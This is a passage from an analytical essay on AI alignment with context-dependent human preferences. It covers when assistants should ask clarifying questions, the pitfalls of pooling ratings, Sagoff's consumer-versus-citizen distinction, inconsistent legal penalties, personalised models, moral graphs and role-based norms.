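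Telling the user that details were omitted also doesn't restore them. When Gemini was instructed to keep critical information and mention any omitted details, the share of its answers with silent omissions fell from 54 to 5 per cent, but the share lacking a critical fact fell only from 68 to 58 per cent. Four of the five assistants restored more of the content when they first listed what anyone in the user's situation must know, without seeing her profile, and only then adapted the answer to her.

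### When a question is worth its cost

Asking respects the user most directly, but it takes up her time. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces the idea of weighing the two to design principles by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a simple rule. The assistant should ask only if

V(after the answer) − V(now) > c.

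V(now) is the expected value of the best action given what the assistant already believes. V(after the answer) is the expected value of the best action once the user has replied, averaged over the replies she might give, and c is the burden the question places on her.

Suppose Ruth asks for comments on a trainee's draft report. The assistant thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she wants the usual blunt comments and a 20 per cent chance that she wants gentle ones. If it is blunt when she wanted gentle comments, she will spend 15 minutes repairing the damage. If it is gentle when she wanted blunt ones, she will spend 5 minutes sharpening them. On average, being blunt wastes 0.20 × 15 = 3 minutes of her time, and being gentle wastes 0.80 × 5 = 4, so the assistant should be blunt if it can't ask. But it should ask if it can, because answering takes her half a minute and a correct answer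 saves the expected 3 minutes.

| Case | Chance she wants gentle comments | Cost of wrongly being blunt | Value of asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee's report, comments go straight to him | 20% | 15 minutes | 3 minutes | yes |
| Her own report | 2% | 15 minutes | 0.3 minutes | no |
| Trainee's report, she can switch versions with a click | 20% | 1 minute | 0.2 minutes | no |
| Report whose comments go straight to a client | 2% | 60 minutes | 1.2 minutes | yes |

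A fixed threshold, such as asking whenever the assistant is less than 90 per cent sure, would get the last two cases wrong. The value of asking also depends on how reliably she can answer. If she answers correctly only nine times in ten, the first question is worth 2.3 minutes instead of 3, and if she has no view and answers at random, it is worth nothing.

The click in the third row illustrates the argument of *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) that when a user can easily correct a result, an assistant can learn what she wants by acting, and asking first often adds nothing. In a household planning task without such corrections, the paper's assistant satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, against 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Language models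 played the users in these experiments, so the effects of annoyance and inattention were assumed. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that one person may supervise several agents at once, so a question about one task also uses up attention that the others need.

Asking questions may also make people check an assistant's replies less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for decisions such as buying a smart lock, and half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. That half felt better understood and more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the replies and more often accepted them unchanged, including replies with a planted mistake. They were most likely to miss a mistake in the part of the decision that a question had covered. For example, a reply might include the professional installation someone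 had asked for but break the requirement to install the lock within a week. Because this group's replies were also tailored to their answers, the study can't show how much of the effect came from the questions alone.

This can reverse the conclusion in Ruth's first case. If answering the question makes her skim the comments, and skimming adds a one-in-twenty chance of missing an error that would lose her an hour, she loses another 3 minutes on average. The total of 3.5 minutes is more than the question saves.

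### What the assistant does to its user

Ruth's preferences have stayed fixed so far, but *Constructive Alignment* collects evidence that people's actions change what they want. People often value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference before, and repeated choices can become commitments.

An assistant that ignores differences between contexts could therefore make its user behave more uniformly. Suppose Ruth wants blunt edits on 20 per cent of her letters and gentle edits on the rest, but the assistant edits all of them bluntly. Because undoing edits is a chore, she rejects only half of the blunt edits she doesn't want, so her record shows that she accepted blunt edits on 60 per cent of her letters. The assistant takes this as confirmation that she prefers them, and after a year she may write to her aunt the way she writes to clients. To prevent this,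 the assistant should give less weight to edits she merely accepted than to edits she chose from two versions.

Keeping her contexts apart carries the opposite risk. An assistant that always edits her letters gently never shows her what a firmer edit would do, so she may keep a habit she would otherwise have dropped. Feng and colleagues call a milder form of this error a filter bubble, in which the assistant offers only suggestions that match a stored preference, even when general ones would also suit the request. The strength of either effect over months of use is unknown, because these benchmarks score separate replies and do not track changes in what users want.

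Occasionally asking Ruth whether an old preference still holds would help prevent entrenchment, but an assistant that considers only the benefit to the current document will hardly ever ask. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that Ruth no longer wants gentle edits, and that she loses 4 minutes on each wrongly edited letter. Asking would save her an average of 0.2 minutes on today's letter, which is less than the half-minute she needs to answer, but 6 minutes over her next 30 letters.

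## Collective values when each person's preferences depend on context

Ruth's assistant has to satisfy only one person, but developers and public bodies often have to set one rule for many. Pooling people's answers across contexts can then overrule what most of them want in one context. Suppose 60 people out of 100 want an assistant to be direct in routine medical answers, such as what a cholesterol result means, and 30 want it to be direct about grief. If the developer asks everyone both questions and pools the replies, 90 out of 200, or 45 per cent, favour directness. A single rule based on that figure would make the assistant gentle everywhere, although most people wanted direct medical answers.

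The rule also depends on which questions people happen to ask. If a share m of the data is about medicine, pooled support for directness is 60m + 30(1 − m) per cent, which passes 50 when m is above two-thirds. With four medical questions in every five, support is 54 per cent, and the assistant will be blunt with the bereaved against the wishes of 70 people out of 100. Nobody has changed her mind. (Pooled scores have another fault, the Borda count result described earlier, by which adding an option that nobody likes best can change which option wins.)

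A separate rule for each context would give both majorities what they want. But someone has to decide which contexts to separate, and whether to count what people want for themselves or what they think everyone should have.

### What people buy and what they vote for

In *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981), the philosopher Mark Sagoff distinguishes between people as consumers, who try to get what they want for themselves, and as citizens, who support what they think is right for the community. Sagoff admits that his own preferences conflict. He speeds but wants the police to enforce the limit, and he buys throwaway bottles while urging his state senator to ban them.

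Another of his examples is a ski resort that Disney wanted to build in Mineral King, a mountain valley in California. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, fought the plan in a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1972, as *Dawn at Mineral King Valley* recounts. A person may look forward to skiing there if the resort opens and still vote against building it.

Most such pairs are choices between different options rather than preference reversals. The skier who buys a ticket chooses between skiing and staying at home, given that the resort exists, whereas when she votes she chooses between a resort and an untouched valley. Similarly, a man who throws away his own bottle may prefer everyone returning bottles, himself included, to nobody returning them, and these preferences are not circular. A planner would be mistaken to take ticket sales as evidence that people had wanted the resort.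 Some of Sagoff's cases sound more like weak self-control, however, since he says he has contempt for the consumer interests he acts on.

Many economists would measure both kinds of preference the same way, by asking what people would pay. In *At the Monument to General Meade*, Sagoff describes a seminar at Gettysburg College in which he provoked his students by proposing to auction the Civil War battlefield to the highest bidder. One student objected that the Park Service should honour the soldiers who died there. Sagoff replied as an economist might, offering to include the amount she would pay to protect the site. She answered that she had said what society ought to do, not what would make her better off, and that no sum could change what the living owed the dead.

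The student was right that a price doesn't show whether a conviction is correct. In *Economic Theory and Environmental Law* (1981), Sagoff adds that an analyst allowed to price convictions can justify any popular policy by setting the price high enough. But a government that spends 40 million dollars on a battlefield can't spend the same money on clinics, so someone has to weigh the two. Sagoff accepts this. He calls it foolish to base policy only on the ideal of a safe workplace or an unspoiled landscape, and he wants Congress to balance such ideals against economic goals. He therefore disagrees with the economists mostly about whether legislators should weigh these goals by argument or analysts should weigh them by adding up payments.

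Economists can reply that ignoring what people buy is paternalistic. In Resources' *Environmental Economics Not Dead but Thriving*, the economist Kopp traces the whole dispute to his profession's rejection of paternalism. However, Sagoff quotes another economist, Stephen Marglin, who saw that a planner can also be paternalistic by overriding people's votes on the basis of what they buy.

The ratings that developers use to train AI systems resemble purchases, because a user says which reply she likes, not how assistants in general should behave. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, describe a person who wants a model to persuade people to vote for his party. Competition could lead such models to run campaigns so persuasive that they damage public debate, and the same person might well vote to ban such campaigns.

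### Punishments that make sense one at a time

The amounts people name also depend on what they are comparing. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) asked 1,035 Texans eligible for jury service to set punitive damages, the extra sums that punish a defendant. Each person judged one case alone and then a second case beside the first. One case in each pair involved physical injury, such as a child who needed hospital treatment after a childproof cap failed, and the other involved financial loss, such as repainted cars sold as new.

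People typically awarded 1 million dollars for an injury when they judged it alone and 2.25 million when they judged it beside a financial case. Awards for financial loss did not change reliably, so being judged second can't by itself explain the increase. People were also willing to pay more to protect human health after considering an environmental cause, such as saving coral reefs. This weakens the case for a single scale of payment, because health would get a different weight in a survey about health alone than in one that also mentions reefs.

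Sunstein and colleagues explain the shift by how people use categories. Most people would call an eagle large and a cabin small, because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. They likewise judge a fraud against other frauds and an injury against other injuries. Their rankings within a category are stable, and people of different ages, incomes and ethnic groups largely agree on them. But the difference in seriousness between categories has little effect until people compare cases from both. People also have no shared sense of how many dollars a given degree of outrage deserves, and mock juries sometimes set awards for the same case that differ by a factor of 100.

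Official penalties show a similar pattern. Among the American civil fines that Sunstein and colleagues collected, the maximum for breaking the law on egg products was 1,000 dollars, or 10,000 with intent to defraud. It makes sense that fraud carries the higher fine. But the maximum for a serious breach of workplace safety was 7,000 dollars, while the maximum for illegally importing a wild bird was 25,000. Few people would defend that difference if they saw the two figures together.

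### Whether a public body should correct the pattern

A large difference in fines may still have a good explanation. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese replied that states may add penalties and that agencies enforce some laws more often than others. Suppose inspectors catch half of all safety breaches but only one smuggled bird in twenty. The average fine per offence, counting undetected ones, is then 3,500 dollars for the employer and 1,250 for the smuggler, which reverses the ranking in the statutes. Sunstein and colleagues, in their answer to critics, *Is Incoherence Outrageous?* (2002), accept that such factors matter but doubt that anyone considered them when setting the fines.

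It is also unclear whether people regard the pattern as their own mistake. The experiment compared people who saw a case first with people who saw it second, and it did not ask anyone to revise their first award. Sunstein and colleagues say people would reject the overall pattern if they saw it, but also observe that incoherence between categories rarely upsets people, even when someone points it out. Under the reconsideration test described earlier, this is weaker evidence of a mistake than if participants had seen both of their choices and changed one.

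Even so, a public body has a stronger reason to correct such differences than a private person, because an employer who pays a fine can fairly ask why someone else paid less for something worse. One way to correct them is to show jurors cases from other categories, but whoever picks those cases could push the award up or down. Another is to have judges adjust awards, and there is some evidence that judges already take a wider view. Three of the critics analysed court records and found that judges set punitive awards much higher relative to compensation in cases of bodily injury, while juries used about the same ratio whether or not anyone was hurt.

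Sunstein and colleagues also suggest a commission that would publish all civil penalties together and propose changes. A systematic formula can make prices consistent without making them sensible. In their own example, Texas valued its wildlife by scoring each species on eight criteria, including scarcity and beauty, and priced an elk at $1 and a loggerhead turtle at $1,050.50. One critic, Mark Kelman, argued that people sometimes judge better within a category than across all of them. Sunstein and colleagues agree, and ask only that officials correct the most conspicuous anomalies. That limited aim is reasonable, because people can agree that the penalties for unsafe workplaces and imported birds are in the wrong order without agreeing on a complete ranking of offences.

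### One standard or a model for each person

AI developers face the same choice between a common scale and separate judgements. They usually use a single standard learned from pooled ratings, so that everyone can know what to expect from the system and an auditor needs to check only one set of behaviour. The main objection is that this standard suppresses minorities. The majority can also change depending on which raters the developer leaves out, as an earlier section described.

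In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues against training models on aggregated preferences. If 60 per cent of raters like direct replies and 40 per cent want more caveats, the model learns to be direct. More people miss out when preferences differ on several features at once. With a 60 to 40 split on each of three unrelated features of style, only about 22 per cent of people get what they want on all three, and 6 per cent get it on none. Gârbacea also appeals to Arrow's theorem, which proves that no way of combining several people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to reward models, as Gârbacea acknowledges, but it supports the weaker claim that every way of combining preferences favours some people over others.

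The proposed alternative is a model that adapts to each person. On LaMP, a test of personalised writing and prediction, such models did 15 to 30 per cent better than models that ignored the user. But adapting to a person is different from adapting to a context. Suppose that 30 of the 100 people want directness about both grief and medicine, 30 want it only about medicine, and 40 never want it, and that everyone asks slightly more questions about medicine than about grief. The table shows how many people get what they want under each design.

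| Design | Medical answers | Answers about grief |
|---|---|---|
| One style for everyone | 40 | 70 |
| One style for each context | 60 | 70 |
| One style for each person | 100 | 70 |
| One style for each person in each context | 100 | 100 |

A model that learns one style for each person still fails 30 people when they are grieving, because it pools each person's preferences across contexts, just as the common standard pooled preferences across people. Gârbacea recognises that the same user may want different replies when exploring a topic than when making an important decision, so the proposal fits the last row better than the third.

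Satisfying users isn't all that counts, so the last row doesn't settle the matter. If every user has a different model, people lose the common standards for comparing models' behaviour, regulating it or complaining of unfair treatment. Gârbacea responds by proposing "bounded personalization", under which a model may freely adapt its tone, length and format. On topics that involve people's values, it may adapt only with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what it has learned. Facts, safety information and anything that could harm other people stay the same for everyone.

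The boundary is harder to draw than these categories suggest. Length counts as style, but a stored preference for short answers can lead to answers that omit critical facts, as the previous section described. People also have to agree on where the boundary lies. Gârbacea would leave that to open deliberation that people can contest, so they would still have to decide collectively, but on fewer questions.

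### Values tied to situations

Klingefjord and colleagues propose a shared standard that varies with context. They object to averaging values because people live in different circumstances and learn as they meet new ones. They define a value as a set of things a person attends to in a choice because those things matter to her in themselves. When she picks a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, being able to talk intimately there counts as part of a value, but the restaurant being open does not.

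Their method, tested on 500 people chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and politics, has four steps:

1. Each person picks one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot. The questions come from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and someone who wants to know which weapons the rioters of 6 January used.
2. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asks what the person would attend to in answering, and often asks about choices in her own life. It summarises her replies on a "values card", which she can edit.
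3. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. Participants say whether the person in the story became wiser.
4. If most agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second for that context. All the arrows together form a "moral graph".

The process took about 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Of all participants, 97 per cent arrived at a card, and even those who began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder" usually did. 89 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their own value had a fair position, including people whose value others had judged less wise. Participants also rated the process above an online vote on general principles, which an earlier attempt to write rules for a chatbot with public input had used. That kind of vote tends to produce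 principles too vague to guide an answer, such as choosing the response with the most good qualities.

The graph can also give more weight to experience than a simple vote does. The researchers ranked values with PageRank, a method first used for web pages, in which an arrow from a highly ranked value counts for more. "Informed autonomy" was the value that women who had considered an abortion expressed most often. As more people took part, it rose in this ranking but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. This result is promising but concerns only one value on one question.

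The stories are the weakest part of the evidence. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may reflect good storytelling. Testing stories in which the same values change in the opposite direction would help show how much. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases may influence the result. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, so they measured approval of the process, not of an assistant's behaviour.

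People can also dispute what counts as one context. A language model wrote the short descriptions of contexts, and the girl's question could fall under "advising someone in distress", "discussing a medical decision" or "speaking with a religious person". Each description could lead to a different value, so whoever writes the descriptions has some control over the answer. Finer descriptions would leave fewer votes for each, and broader ones would bring back pooling. The cards may already be broad, since participants endorsed values from other questions as often as values from their own, 38 per cent of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the values will carry over to new situations, but the same result would occur if the cards were general enough to suit almost any question.

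Some conflicts remain even within a single context. The graph contained one small cycle of values, and the researchers ignored its arrows. They expect such cycles where one side can win only if the other loses, and suggest voting or separate personal models for those cases.

### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject the assumption that AI systems should be aligned with preferences, whether one user's or all of humanity's. They propose that each system follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the role negotiate those standards. People could then have many systems for different purposes without first agreeing on a single set of values.

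Human professions already work somewhat like this. A pharmacist has to warn a customer about a dangerous combination of drugs, even if the customer says she would rather not hear it, and nobody surveys customers to check whether most agree. Roles also settle some disputes about context. An assistant that explains test results can be direct, and one that works for a bereavement charity can be gentle, because people know which one they are talking to.

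Roles help less with a general-purpose assistant, which may get questions about cholesterol and a funeral from the same person in one evening. Its standards would have to cover how to treat each question, so designers would still need to separate contexts within the role. Designers also can't always copy the standards from human jobs. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that the best role for an AI system in therapy may differ from a human therapist's.

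The hardest question is who sets the norms. If every party must agree, any one of them can block a standard the others want. Otherwise, the outcome depends on who is invited and who can walk away without losing much. A hospital's patients, their relatives, its doctors and its insurers might disagree about how plainly its assistant should describe a poor prognosis. If they can't settle it, the hospital will probably decide, since it pays for the assistant.
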